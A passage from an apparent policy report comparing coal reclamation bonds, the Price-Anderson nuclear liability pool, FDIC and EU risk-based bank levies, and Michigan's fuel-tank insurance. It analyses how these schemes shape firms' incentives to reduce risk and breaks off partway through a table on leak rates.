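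Virginia Conservation Network's *Reclaiming Coal Mines* recommends requiring full-cost bonds for new permits in Virginia, whose bond pool is short of money, but concedes that this would not fix the shortfall for existing mines. In 2026 OSMRE approved part of Ohio's plan to revise its pool and let applicants post a full-cost bond instead, according to PolicyRisk's *OSM Greenlights More West Virginia Mining Bond Updates*. Letting operators choose could hurt the pool, because financially strong operators can get full-cost bonds most easily. If they leave, the pool loses their fees and keeps the operators most likely to fail.

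### How much money is missing

Operators forfeited more than 450 bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. Excluding bond pools, the money was enough to reclaim the land in 52% of cases and too little in 22%. Regulators had not yet determined the cost in the rest. Bonds therefore fell short in about 30% of the cases with a known result. GAO did not collect data on the size of the shortfalls.

In 2021, Appalachian Voices applied per-acre costs to the land that still needed work and estimated that reclaiming modern mines in seven eastern states would cost $7.5 billion to $9.8 billion, compared with about $3.8 billion of bonds. The bond figure is plausible, since GAO's 2017 data give about $3.5 billion for Alabama, Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Tennessee, Virginia and West Virginia. The gap of $3.7 billion to $6 billion is roughly what would be missing if every operator failed at once and the pools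 were empty. Taxpayers are likely to pay less, because solvent operators will reclaim their own mines and pools will cover some of the rest.

Many operators are slow to reclaim their land. GAO's second *Coal Mine Reclamation* report, released in November 2026, found that of more than 5,000 coal permits, over half had produced no coal since 2000. Operators have reclaimed or are reclaiming some of those sites, but hundreds remain unreclaimed. *Hundreds of nonoperating Appalachian coal mines sit uncleaned* (Ward 2026) reports that OSMRE does not systematically track what these idle mines will cost.

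A bond does little to discourage an operator from delaying reclamation. Suppose reclamation costs $10 million, a surety bond for that amount costs 2% a year, and the operator can earn 8% on its money. Waiting a year costs $200,000 in premiums but earns $800,000. The operator gains from waiting even if reclamation costs rise by 3%, and it could go bankrupt during each year of delay. A premium that rose each year after mining stopped would remove this advantage.

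Federal oversight is also weakening. OSMRE's staff fell from 408 in 2024 to 265 in May 2026, and agency officials told GAO that the cuts had affected oversight. OSMRE's *Wyoming Regulatory Program* (2026) sought comments on a proposal to let the state treat some reductions in the estimated cost of filling a pit as "bond adjustments" rather than "bond releases". Releases normally require public notice and an inspection, so the change could let operators reduce their bonds with less scrutiny.

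## Price-Anderson and pooled coverage for nuclear accidents

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, if an accident at any large American reactor costs the public more than private insurance covers, the owners of large reactors must pay a retrospective premium of up to $158 million per reactor. The industry's pool holds no money before an accident, unlike the bond pools that coal operators pay into in advance. The Act also caps what the industry owes.

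### The layers, step by step

The plant's own insurance pays first. Each site, however many reactors it has, must carry the most liability cover that private insurers offer, currently $500 million. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The average site paid about $1.5 million for this cover in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

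If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool split the excess equally per reactor. The pool consists of the 94 operating reactors and San Onofre 1, a closed reactor in California that still takes part. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these limits for a single accident:

| Who pays | Most they pay | Running total |
|---|---|---|
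| The site's private insurer | $500 million | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of 95 reactors, $158.0 million each | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
| The same owners, through a 5% surcharge of $7.9 million each | $0.75 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Whoever Congress chooses | No set amount | |

The surcharge applies only if a court finds that claims may exceed the first $15.5 billion. Above $16.3 billion, the act commits Congress to provide "full and prompt compensation" but doesn't specify where the money would come from. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate in *Senate Report 109-99* (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, 2005) mentions further industry charges or general government funds as options.

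Suppose an accident does $5 billion of damage to the public. The insurer pays $500 million, and each reactor's share of the remaining $4.5 billion is about $47 million. If the damage is $50 billion, the insurer and the pool pay $16.3 billion, and Congress has to decide what to do about the other $33.7 billion.

No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the whole pool can collect at most $2.3 billion a year and would take more than six years to pay in full. Earth Track, a critic of energy subsidies, objects that this delay makes the payments worth less than their face value. At a 5% discount rate, $158 million paid on this schedule is worth about $132 million today.

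Owners might also struggle to pay. As with the coal pools, the event that triggers the bill could hurt every member at once, for example if regulators shut other reactors after an accident. The NRC can let an owner in financial hardship defer part of its share, with interest. It can also guarantee the payments in return for a claim on the plant. If the yearly limit leaves too little money for victims, the NRC can ask Congress for an advance, which the industry repays through later premiums.

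The act makes claims easier to bring. It channels liability to the reactor's owner, so victims don't have to work out whether the owner or one of its suppliers was at fault. After a severe release, the owner must also waive most of its legal defenses. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the NRC, explains that claimants then need to prove only their injury or loss, its amount, and that the radioactive material caused it. Proving the cause may still be difficult for an illness such as cancer, which has many other causes.

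### How Congress set the amounts

In 1957 insurers were willing to provide only $60 million of cover, and utilities and their suppliers did not want to be liable for damages above that amount. Congress committed the government to pay up to $500 million in damages beyond the private insurance, and capped total liability at $560 million, the sum of the two. Plants paid for this government indemnity through a fee based on their maximum power.

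In 1975 Congress began replacing the indemnity with the industry pool. The pool grew with each new reactor. When the 80th was added in November 1982, the pool and private insurance together exceeded $560 million, which ended the indemnity for large operating reactors. Insurance supplied $160 million of the total, so each reactor's share of the pool must have been only about $5 million.

Congress raised the maximum premium to $63 million per reactor in 1988, which brought the overall cap to about $7 billion. In 2005 it set the maximum at $95.8 million and the yearly limit at $15 million, with inflation adjustments at least every five years. The latest adjustment raised the maximum from $131.1 million to the current $158 million (Federal Register, 2023), and the next is due in 2028.

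Congress and the NRC based these amounts on what insurers would sell and what owners could afford, rather than on expected harm. Arceneaux and colleagues tested the finances of selected owners and concluded that they could afford yearly assessments of $20 million to $50 million. The current limit is near the bottom of that range. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the private layer has barely grown since 1957, adjusted for inflation. Nearly all the real growth in coverage has come from the pool, which shrinks by $158 million whenever a reactor leaves.

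In 2024 Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065. A draft of the report by Arceneaux and colleagues had recommended a 10-year extension, to give Congress an earlier chance to respond to plant closures and new types of reactor. The expiry date affects only new reactors, since existing ones keep their coverage for as long as they operate.

New types of reactor already expose gaps in the rules. Reactors under 100 megawatts don't join the pool and still have a federal indemnity. NuScale has proposed plants of up to six 77-megawatt reactors. Such a plant could meet the current rules with one insurance policy of at most $74 million, and the government would cover further damage up to a total of $560 million. Six 120-megawatt reactors would join the pool, but would count as one reactor and owe one premium instead of six.

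### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

No accident has ever required payments from the pool. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million, including $29 million in expenses such as legal costs.

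Three Mile Island showed that insurers could pay many small claims quickly, but it did not test whether dozens of reactor owners would pay large assessments year after year for an accident at someone else's plant.

The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damages to the public, over five times what the American industry would owe for one accident. But three reactors released radioactive material at Fukushima, and the Service calculates that liability for a similar American disaster would be capped at $47.8 billion. The industry would then cover about half of $90 billion in damages, and owners would owe nearly $500 million for each reactor in the pool.

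Other comparisons give a larger gap. Arceneaux and colleagues put Fukushima's damages above $200 billion, and Earth Track calculates that the liabilities were more than 15 times the American pool. Earth Track uses the Japanese government's estimate of cleanup costs. If that estimate includes cleaning up the plant itself, the comparison is too broad, because American owners insure that separately.

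A Japanese accident is also an imperfect guide to American ones, because population and reactor design differ. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates of the economic damage outside American plants in their most extreme accident scenarios. The estimates ranged from $6 billion to $57 billion, so the pool would cover the lowest in full but less than a third of the highest.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

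A nuclear plant owner that doesn't have to pay for the worst accidents saves the cost of insuring against them. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to measure this saving. They used the premiums for the first $160 million of coverage and an NRC estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident to fit a curve relating the size of an accident to its probability. They then used the curve to estimate the expected damage above the liability cap.

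Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on that article, argued that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. The estimates per reactor per year are:

| | Under the $560 million cap | Under the 1988 cap of about $7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $60 million | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |

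The disagreement is about what insurers pay after a large accident. Let f(q) be the yearly probability density of an accident that does q million dollars of damage, ignoring accidents below $1 million. The insurer pays the first $160 million of any accident, however large, so its expected yearly cost is

∫₁¹⁶⁰ q f(q) dq + 160 ∫₁₆₀^∞ f(q) dq.

Dubin and Rothwell left out the second term, as if insurers paid nothing once the damage passed $160 million. They therefore attributed the whole cost of cover, about $280,000 a year, to smaller accidents, which made those accidents look too likely and raised the curve for larger ones as well.

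The correction is right about the contracts, but the result still depends heavily on assumptions about the worst accidents. The worst case in the American calculation was a yearly chance of 8 in 10 million of an accident costing at least $10 billion. If such accidents cost exactly $10 billion, they would add only $8,000 a year to expected damage, so nearly all of the estimated subsidy comes from the assumed shape of the curve. Using the same method for a Canadian reactor, Heyes and Liston-Heyes report in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000) a subsidy of 0.67 million to 208 million Canadian dollars a year, depending on which expert view of the worst case they used.

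Heyes later rejected both sets of American estimates in an article for *Regulation* (2002). Both rely on the assumption that someone at the insurance company knows the true risk and has priced it correctly, but "of course, no such person exists," he wrote. He guessed that the subsidy was between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The high end isn't credible as a yearly cost, since it is several times the wholesale price of electricity. Even the low end is about $39 million a year for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, more than either estimate for the 1988 cap.

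NIRS, a group that opposes nuclear power, cites a much lower 1975 estimate by GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, that extra insurance would cost $317,000 to $403,000 per reactor a year in 2001 dollars. All these figures predate the current cap, which leaves less damage uncovered than the earlier caps did. It is reasonable to conclude that the subsidy exists, but not to rely on any particular estimate of its size.

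Supporters of the act have denied that it is a subsidy. Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, told a Senate subcommittee that customers pay for the coverage through their electricity bills. Heyes replied that this argument applies only to the insurance that owners buy. Others have pointed out that the government has never had to pay for damage above the cap. But the protection has value even if it is never used, just as a driver whose car insurance the government paid for would be better off even without a crash.

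Rothwell, who produced the original estimate with Dubin, later made a better argument for the act. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"* quotes his conclusion that there had been "no direct subsidy", because the public gets more compensation under the act than under ordinary liability.

Suppose a company worth $5 billion owns one reactor, and an accident there does $20 billion of damage to the public. With unlimited liability and $500 million of insurance, victims would get at most $5.5 billion before the company went bankrupt. Under Price-Anderson they get $16.3 billion even if Congress adds nothing. But the company's own payment for the public's losses falls from $5 billion to $166 million. Under either system, the company would probably also lose its reactor, which gives it a strong reason to avoid accidents. The act therefore compensates victims well but weakens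 the owner's incentive to prevent harm beyond the plant.

Supporters also argue that nobody would build reactors without a cap. Equipment suppliers and power companies have told Congress this since 1957. If they are right, that explains why the industry wants the cap, but Heyes argues that Congress still needs a reason to think the reactors are worth the cost to everyone else.

### Did pooling make operators watch one another?

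In December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, credits Price-Anderson for this. In this account, the accident made owners realize that they were one another's insurers, so they sent inspectors to every plant.

*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) gives a more convincing explanation than the pooled premium, which is that utilities feared another accident anywhere would close every reactor, since the country had other ways to make electricity. One chief executive told the others, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." The premium is an unlikely explanation because at the time it could cost an owner only about $5 million per reactor, and Three Mile Island never triggered it. Outside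 pressure also mattered. A panel set up by President Carter had recommended such a body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

Even today the pool gives owners little financial reason to be careful. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. Halving that chance at one reactor saves the public about $250,000 a year in expected harm but saves the reactor's owner only about $800 in expected premiums. Halving the chance at all 95 reactors would save that owner only about $75,000 a year, too little to pay for much monitoring. A company that owns a fifth of the reactors has a stronger incentive, because it pays a fifth of every pooled bill.

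Private liability premiums depend on how well a company runs its plant, because American Nuclear Insurers inspects each site and can add a surcharge. Trout reports that the insurer's ratings correlate with the NRC's assessments and INPO's safety index. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious reactor damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while an official report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review found the insurers' figure closer to the actual record. That supports their judgment of how often accidents start, but not of how much damage the worst would do. The average premium is $1.5 million per site, so the surcharges are unlikely to matter much to a large utility.

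A separate insurer covers damage to the plant itself. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers paid for claims and legal costs. The NRC then required owners to insure against such costs, and it now requires at least $1.06 billion of cover per site. Owners buy this cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the utilities it insures. If NEIL runs short of money, it can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, though it had never done so by 2019, according to Captive International (2019).

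NEIL also requires its members to belong to INPO, as Trout notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which proposes mandatory insurance for AI developers. A utility that left INPO would therefore have trouble insuring its plant. This requirement links insurance to peer inspection much more clearly than the pooled premium does.

INPO relies heavily on embarrassment. Its inspectors examine a plant's staff, equipment, procedures and management, and had carried out more than 1,200 reviews by 2010. At an annual meeting, INPO shows the chief executives how every company scored, from one (best) to five (worst). It used to send its written reports to the whole industry, but executives worried about the risks of candid criticism, and the reports became too tactful. INPO now sends each report only to the plant's owner, which makes the inspectors more candid but prevents the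 public from checking their work.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much pressure INPO can put on a plant's owner. Repeated inspections found serious problems, and the owner, Philadelphia Electric, failed to fix them. INPO's president wrote to the chief executive and met the company's leaders, but the results of the next inspection were still bad. INPO then formed an industry panel, which harshly criticized senior management, and the company's board pushed the top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the changes, and safety and reliability improved. INPO cannot close a plant itself, but it had shared its warnings with the NRC, which has that power.

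American reactors have become much more reliable since Three Mile Island. Taylor and Wolak report that unplanned shutdowns became less frequent and that output rose from under 50% of capacity in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010. They consider INPO a major reason, but the NRC also changed its oversight, and companies that ran several plants took over many of the others. State regulators and electricity markets also began rewarding owners for keeping reactors running, so owners had reason to prevent breakdowns even without INPO. Fewer breakdowns probably mean fewer chances for a serious accident, but such accidents are too rare for the record to show how much INPO reduced the risk.

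## Bank insurance premiums and resolution levies that vary with risk

Most of the levies described so far cost a careful firm as much as a careless one, but since 1993 American banks have paid premiums that depend on how risky each bank is. The premiums go to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency that normally guarantees up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. The FDIC insures more than 4,000 banks and has dealt with thousands of bank failures, so it has much better data for estimating risk than a regulator of oil wells or reactors.

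### Why a single price rewards risk

Uninsured lenders ask a risky bank for more interest or take their money elsewhere, but insured depositors have little reason to do either. If every bank also pays the same insurance premium, a bank can take bigger risks without paying more for its funds. Its shareholders keep the profits if the risks pay off. If the risks lead to losses, the shareholders lose only what they invested, and the insurer covers the remaining loss to insured depositors.

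Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, showed how to put a price on this. A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price. Deposit insurance gives a bank's owners something similar, because if the bank's assets are worth less than its deposits, the owners can walk away and leave the assets to the insurer, which pays the depositors in full. With assets worth V and insured deposits of D, the insurer loses D − V if the bank is insolvent and nothing otherwise. That is the payoff of a put option on the bank's assets, so the standard option formula gives the value of the guarantee:

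G = D·N(−d₂) − V·N(−d₁),

where d₁ = [ln(V/D) + σ²T/2]/(σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

V is the current value of the bank's assets, D is the present value of what the bank owes its insured depositors, and T is the number of years until the insurer next checks whether the bank is solvent. The volatility σ is roughly the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in the assets' value, and N is the cumulative normal distribution. Economists still use this approach, and the Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* applies it to digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value.

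A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of assets, funded entirely by insured deposits and shareholders' equity. The insurer checks the bank once a year. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| | Asset volatility 4% | Asset volatility 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits of $92 billion | $26 million (3 basis points of deposits) | $589 million (64 basis points) |
| Deposits of $96 billion | $314 million (33 basis points) | $1,525 million (159 basis points) |

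For decades the standard American premium was a twelfth of 1% of deposits, before rebates. A bank with $92 billion of deposits would pay $77 million at that rate. If the bank's volatility is 4%, the guarantee is worth about $26 million, a third of the premium. If its volatility doubles, the guarantee is worth $589 million, but the premium stays the same. Doubling volatility therefore gains the bank's shareholders $563 million at the insurer's expense.

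The formula is better at showing which banks should pay more than at setting the exact premium. It assumes that the logarithms of asset values follow a normal distribution, and it requires the volatility of those assets, which nobody can observe directly because most bank loans rarely trade. It also does not account for the regulator's power to make a weak bank raise capital before it fails. Banks, like coal operators, tend to fail together, so even fair premiums could be too low to cover the losses in a bad year.

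### From flat premiums to risk ratings

Until the end of 1992, the FDIC charged every bank the same rate for deposit insurance. The savings and loan crisis of the 1980s discredited this arrangement. Savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made mortgages, had a separate government insurer that also charged a flat premium. High interest rates made many of them insolvent, but regulators let them stay open. Their owners had little left to lose and could fund speculative investments with new insured deposits. The crisis bankrupted the insurer and cost taxpayers more than $120 billion.

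In 1991, Congress ordered the FDIC to base banks' insurance premiums on risk. Starting in 1993, the agency sorted banks into nine categories by combining three capital levels with three supervisory groups. LegalFix's *Section 327.9* reproduces a later version of the rule, in which supervisory group A contains financially sound banks with a few minor weaknesses and group C contains banks that pose a "substantial probability of loss" to the fund. Premiums initially ranged from 23 to 31 basis points, so the riskiest banks paid a rate only about a third higher than the safest.

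More than 90% of banks paid no premium between 1996 and 2006. Once the fund reached its target of 1.25% of insured deposits, the FDIC cut the rate for the top group to zero, and Congress barred it from charging those banks while the fund stayed above the target. New banks joined without contributing, and existing ones could add billions of dollars in insured deposits without paying premiums on them. Weak banks still paid, but a bank that barely qualified for the top group owed the same as the safest bank in the country.

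Congress changed the law in 2006, and the FDIC began charging every bank again in 2007, too late to build much of a reserve before the financial crisis. By the end of 2009 the fund was $20.9 billion in deficit. The FDIC had to levy a special charge and make banks pay three years of premiums in advance, which brought in about $46 billion. According to a later analysis of both crises, described in an FDIC memo, moderate, steady premiums would have kept the fund out of deficit if the agency had managed dividends and rate cuts properly. The fund would have needed to hold more than 2% of insured deposits before the first crisis and about 2% before the second.

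The FDIC's long-term target is now 2%. If the fund exceeds it, the agency plans to lower premiums in steps instead of suspending them. The legal minimum is 1.35%, and the FDIC has eight years to restore the fund if it falls below that. This happened in 2020, without any large bank failure, because customers deposited so much money during the pandemic that the ratio fell. By mid-2026 the ratio had recovered to 1.48%, according to the FDIC.

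### What banks pay now

A bank's premium is its assessment base multiplied by its rate. The base is roughly everything the bank has borrowed, calculated as its average total assets minus its average tangible equity. Before 2011 the base was domestic deposits, so a bank could reduce its premium by borrowing in other ways.

Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026) explains how the FDIC sets deposit insurance premium rates. For a bank with less than $10 billion of assets, the FDIC combines seven financial ratios with the bank's CAMELS ratings. These are examiners' grades, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The FDIC chose the ratios and ratings because they help predict whether a bank will fail within three years. For larger banks, it uses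 a scorecard that combines CAMELS ratings with forward-looking financial measures, and it can adjust the score for risks the scorecard misses.

Established small banks start from a rate of 5 to 32 basis points a year, according to the Kansas City Fed. A bank with $5 billion of assets and $500 million of tangible equity pays this rate on the $4.5 billion difference, which comes to between $2.25 million and $14.4 million. That gap gives the bank a much stronger reason to stay safe than the nine groups did. But the highest rate is only about six times the lowest, while the guarantees in the table above range from 3 to 159 basis points. Supervisors narrow the real range of the guarantees by intervening early, though probably not enough to stop the safest banks from subsidizing the riskiest.

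In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting rates by two basis points for small banks and one for large banks. The proposal would also raise the dividing line between them from $10 billion to $30 billion. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that FDIC Chairman Travis Hill cited the fund's recovery as the reason. The proposal, which includes a new discount for large banks, could reduce premiums by about $4.3 billion a year, or 35%. The cuts would largely undo the FDIC's 2023 increase, which was meant to rebuild the fund. The fund is still well short of the agency's 2% target, and cutting premiums in good years left it short of money before 2008.

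The new discount would reward large banks for making themselves easier to sell if they fail. A bank would save half a basis point by showing that it can put all the documents a buyer needs into an online data room within 48 hours. It would save another half basis point by giving the FDIC temporary access to its data systems. For a bank with a base of $200 billion, each half basis point is worth $10 million a year. A quick sale can reduce the cost of a failure, though neither step makes failure less likely. The FDIC can check directly whether a bank has taken each step.

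### The failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to technology start-ups and held their cash. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. In March 2023 depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed. Signature Bank failed two days later, and First Republic Bank in May.

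The FDIC scores large banks such as SVB individually instead of placing them in premium categories. It doesn't publish their rates, which depend partly on confidential supervisory ratings. What is known about those ratings suggests that SVB's premiums were too low for the risk it posed. ABA Banking Journal reports that supervisors had identified weaknesses at SVB but did not downgrade its overall rating until August 2022, seven months before it failed. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's changing risks. First Republic kept an overall rating of 2 from 2018 until it failed, and RegReport's *First Republic Bank was rated 2 throughout four years* (2023) notes that examiners raised its liquidity grade to 1 in 2021 despite its reliance on uninsured deposits.

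If supervisors underrate a danger, a premium based on their ratings will not reflect that danger. The purely financial measures also missed some risks. One of them gave banks credit for "core" deposits, which excluded brokered deposits and large time deposits but included uninsured checking accounts. SVB's customers kept a lot of money in such accounts and could withdraw it instantly.

A higher premium might have changed SVB's behavior if the FDIC had charged it early enough. Large banks' base rates in 2022 ran from 3 to 30 basis points. On a base of $200 billion, roughly SVB's size, a bank would pay $60 million to $600 million a year. SVB's parent company earned about $1.5 billion in 2022, so moving from the lowest rate to the highest would have cost it about a third of its profit. That is a far stronger incentive than a nuclear plant's owner gets from the pooled premium. PYMNTS's *SVB's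 Collapse Cost $16 Billion, and Fed's Watchdog Wants to Know Why* reports an estimate that SVB's failure cost the fund $16.1 billion. Even at the top rate, SVB's premiums would have taken about 27 years to cover that loss.

The cost was so high because the government also protected uninsured depositors. On March 12, 2023, the Treasury Secretary invoked an exception for systemic risk, which let the FDIC cover every deposit at SVB and Signature. In March 2024 the FDIC estimated that the two failures would cost $22.5 billion, of which $19.2 billion was for uninsured deposits.

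The FDIC must by law recover the cost of using this exception through a special assessment. It charged each banking organization 3.36 basis points a quarter, for eight quarters, on uninsured deposits above $5 billion. An organization with $55 billion of uninsured deposits therefore owed 0.000336 × $50 billion, or $16.8 million a quarter. Only 114 organizations had to pay. These large banks probably had the most to gain from stopping the panic, since their uninsured depositors might have been the next to withdraw their money.

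SVB and Signature paid none of the bill, which depended on deposits at the end of 2022, before the failures. This made it the kind of backward-looking charge that the IMF staff had recommended for recovering money already spent.

The estimated cost later fell to $16.7 billion. FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025) explains that the original rate would have collected about $250 million too much, so the FDIC cut the last quarterly rate to 2.97 basis points. Banks will get credits against their ordinary premiums if the final cost is lower still, and will owe one more payment if it is higher. The largest uncertainty was a $1.71 billion claim by the trust that succeeded SVB's parent company. PYMNTS's *Judge Blocks SVB Parent From Shifting $1.71 Billion Loss to FDIC* reports that the trust lost in August 2026. If that ruling becomes final, the banks could get back about a tenth of what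 they paid.

The special assessment worked very well as a way of raising money after a disaster. The banks paid slightly more than the entire American nuclear pool could owe for one accident, and took 21 months to do so, whereas reactor owners would have more than six years. But the banking industry is much larger, and the charge came after the panic had ended, when most banks could easily afford it.

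### Europe's Single Resolution Fund

The Single Resolution Fund helps pay for restructuring or winding down failing banks in the 21 countries of the European Union's Banking Union. Deposit insurance there is separate and mostly national. Banks built up the resolution fund from 2016 to 2023, and its target is at least 1% of the deposits that national schemes insure.

Each year's contributions started from a total, T, that the Single Resolution Board, the agency in charge of the fund, wanted to collect. Apart from the smallest banks, which paid fixed sums, a bank's contribution depended on its size and risk:

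cᵢ = T × BᵢRᵢ / ΣBⱼRⱼ.

Bᵢ is the bank's liabilities minus its own capital and insured deposits, with some adjustments. Rᵢ is a risk multiplier between 0.8 and 1.5, based on measures such as the bank's capital, its funding and its importance to the financial system. The sum covers all the banks that share the bill.

Suppose two banks of equal size have to raise €10 million between them. If one has a multiplier of 0.8 and the other 1.5, they pay about €3.5 million and €6.5 million. The riskier bank can save €1.5 million by bringing its multiplier down to 0.8, so it has a reason to improve. But it would save the same amount if its competitor's multiplier rose to 1.5. Because the total is fixed, each bank's payment depends on its risk relative to the others, and no bank pays more if all their multipliers rise by the same proportion.

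Since 2024 even that incentive has been missing, because the fund is full. It held over €81 billion at the end of 2025, and the Single Resolution Board announced in February 2026 that banks would probably owe nothing for a third year in a row. According to the Board's *2026 SRF contributions cycle*, it checks every year whether the fund has dropped below its target. Until the fund drops below that target, a European bank can become much riskier without owing it anything, as most American banks could with their own deposit insurance fund before 2007.

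Banks have also repeatedly challenged the calculations in court. The EU's General Court annulled three of the Board's decisions, according to GlobalCapital's *EU Court backs banks suing Single Resolution Board over fund contributions*. A recurring problem is that each bank's bill depends on confidential data about all the others, so no bank can fully check its own bill. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that the Board could keep such data secret but had to explain its calculations better than it had. Disputes can last for years. According to a court record on Lexploria, the Austrian bank Hypo Vorarlberg received a new decision on its 2016 contribution in December 2022, and its challenge to that decision was still before the General Court in April 2025.

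### When banks trade one risk for another

After the 2008 crisis, many European governments also introduced simpler levies on banks. Britain taxed liabilities other than insured deposits at 0.05% to 0.10%, and the Netherlands taxed a similar base at 0.033% to 0.066%, according to Tax Foundation's *Bank Taxes in Europe*. Hungary, Poland and Slovenia taxed assets instead, which gives a bank no reason to replace borrowing with equity. Some of these levies, including Britain's, go into the general budget and so are not hazard levies, but they still provide evidence of how banks respond to a charge on one kind of risk.

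Devereux, Johannesen and Vella (2019) found in *Can taxes tame the banks?* that banks exposed to the levies on borrowing relied more on equity, as governments had intended. But those banks also bought riskier assets, which undid some of the benefit. Any fall in total risk was concentrated among banks that posed little or no threat to financial stability. In an earlier version of the paper, Devereux and colleagues reported that the safer funding clearly outweighed the riskier assets at banks with high capital ratios, while the two effects canceled out exactly at banks with low capital ratios.

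Banks might do this because a levy on borrowing makes equity relatively cheaper, so they use more of it. Capital rules require more equity for riskier assets, so a bank with extra equity can hold riskier loans and still comply. Those loans pay more interest, which helps the bank recover the cost of the levy.

Suppose the bank with $96 billion of deposits and 4% asset volatility responds to a levy by replacing $4 billion of deposits with equity. Under the option formula, the value of its guarantee falls from $314 million to $26 million. If the bank then switches to assets with a volatility of about 6.6%, the guarantee is worth about $314 million again, so the insurer is no better off even though the bank pays less levy.

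The evidence is inconclusive. The levies were a few hundredths of a percent and arrived while regulators were tightening capital rules and several European governments were in financial trouble, so their effect is hard to isolate. The pattern is plausible, though, and it is worrying that the weakest banks seem to have offset the most.

The obvious remedy is to charge for risk in both funding and assets, as the FDIC and the Single Resolution Board try to do. A bank can then avoid the charge only by taking risks that the formula measures badly, but every formula measures some risks badly. SVB's bonds, for example, carried almost no risk of default and required little capital because most were backed by the US government or its agencies, yet they lost enough value to ruin the bank.

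## Whether the levies made industries safer

The levies on chemicals, oil, nuclear electricity and coal do not fall when a firm takes more care, so they can improve safety directly only by raising prices and reducing sales. They are too small to change either much. The prices in this table are round figures close to American prices while the levies applied. The last column assumes that producers pass the whole levy on to customers and that a 1% price increase cuts sales by 0.5% (an elasticity of −0.5).

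| Levy | Rate | Assumed price | Share of price | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superfund tax on ethylene | $9.74 a ton | $500 | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Superfund tax on crude oil | 18 cents a barrel | $70 | 0.26% | 0.13% |
| Oil spill tax (until 2025) | 9 cents a barrel | $70 | 0.13% | 0.06% |
| Nuclear waste fee (until 2014) | 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | 10 cents | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Coal fee, western surface mine | 22.4 cents a ton | $15 | 1.5% | 0.7% |
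| Coal fee, eastern underground mine | 9.6 cents a ton | $80 | 0.12% | 0.06% |

Most published elasticities for oil and electricity lie between 0 and −1, and even at −1 the reductions would only double. Buyers of coal and ethylene may respond more, because they can switch to natural gas or to other suppliers. But if spills are proportional to the amount of oil shipped, the spill tax prevented only about one spill in 1,500.

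### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The closest thing to an experiment comparing flat and risk-rated charges comes from gas stations. Their underground tanks corrode and leak fuel into groundwater, and a bad leak can cost more to clean up than a small station will ever earn. In the late 1980s the federal government began requiring tank owners to carry $1 million of insurance per leak or join a state fund with similar cover. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a fund. Such funds typically charged $100 a year per tank, whatever its age or condition, and a motor fuel tax covered the rest of their costs.

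The Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its fuel tax by 0.8 cents a gallon and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change, using records of about 236,000 tanks.

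Private premiums depended heavily on the tank's construction and age. In 2004 one large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak added 10% to 20%. The savings on premiums could exceed the cost of precautions. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more than a single-walled one but saved over $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value. An owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 by replacing them a year sooner, while bringing the expense forward cost about $2,700.

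The number of leaks per 100 facilities each year, counting closed facilities as well as open ones, changed as follows:

| | 1990–1994 | 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
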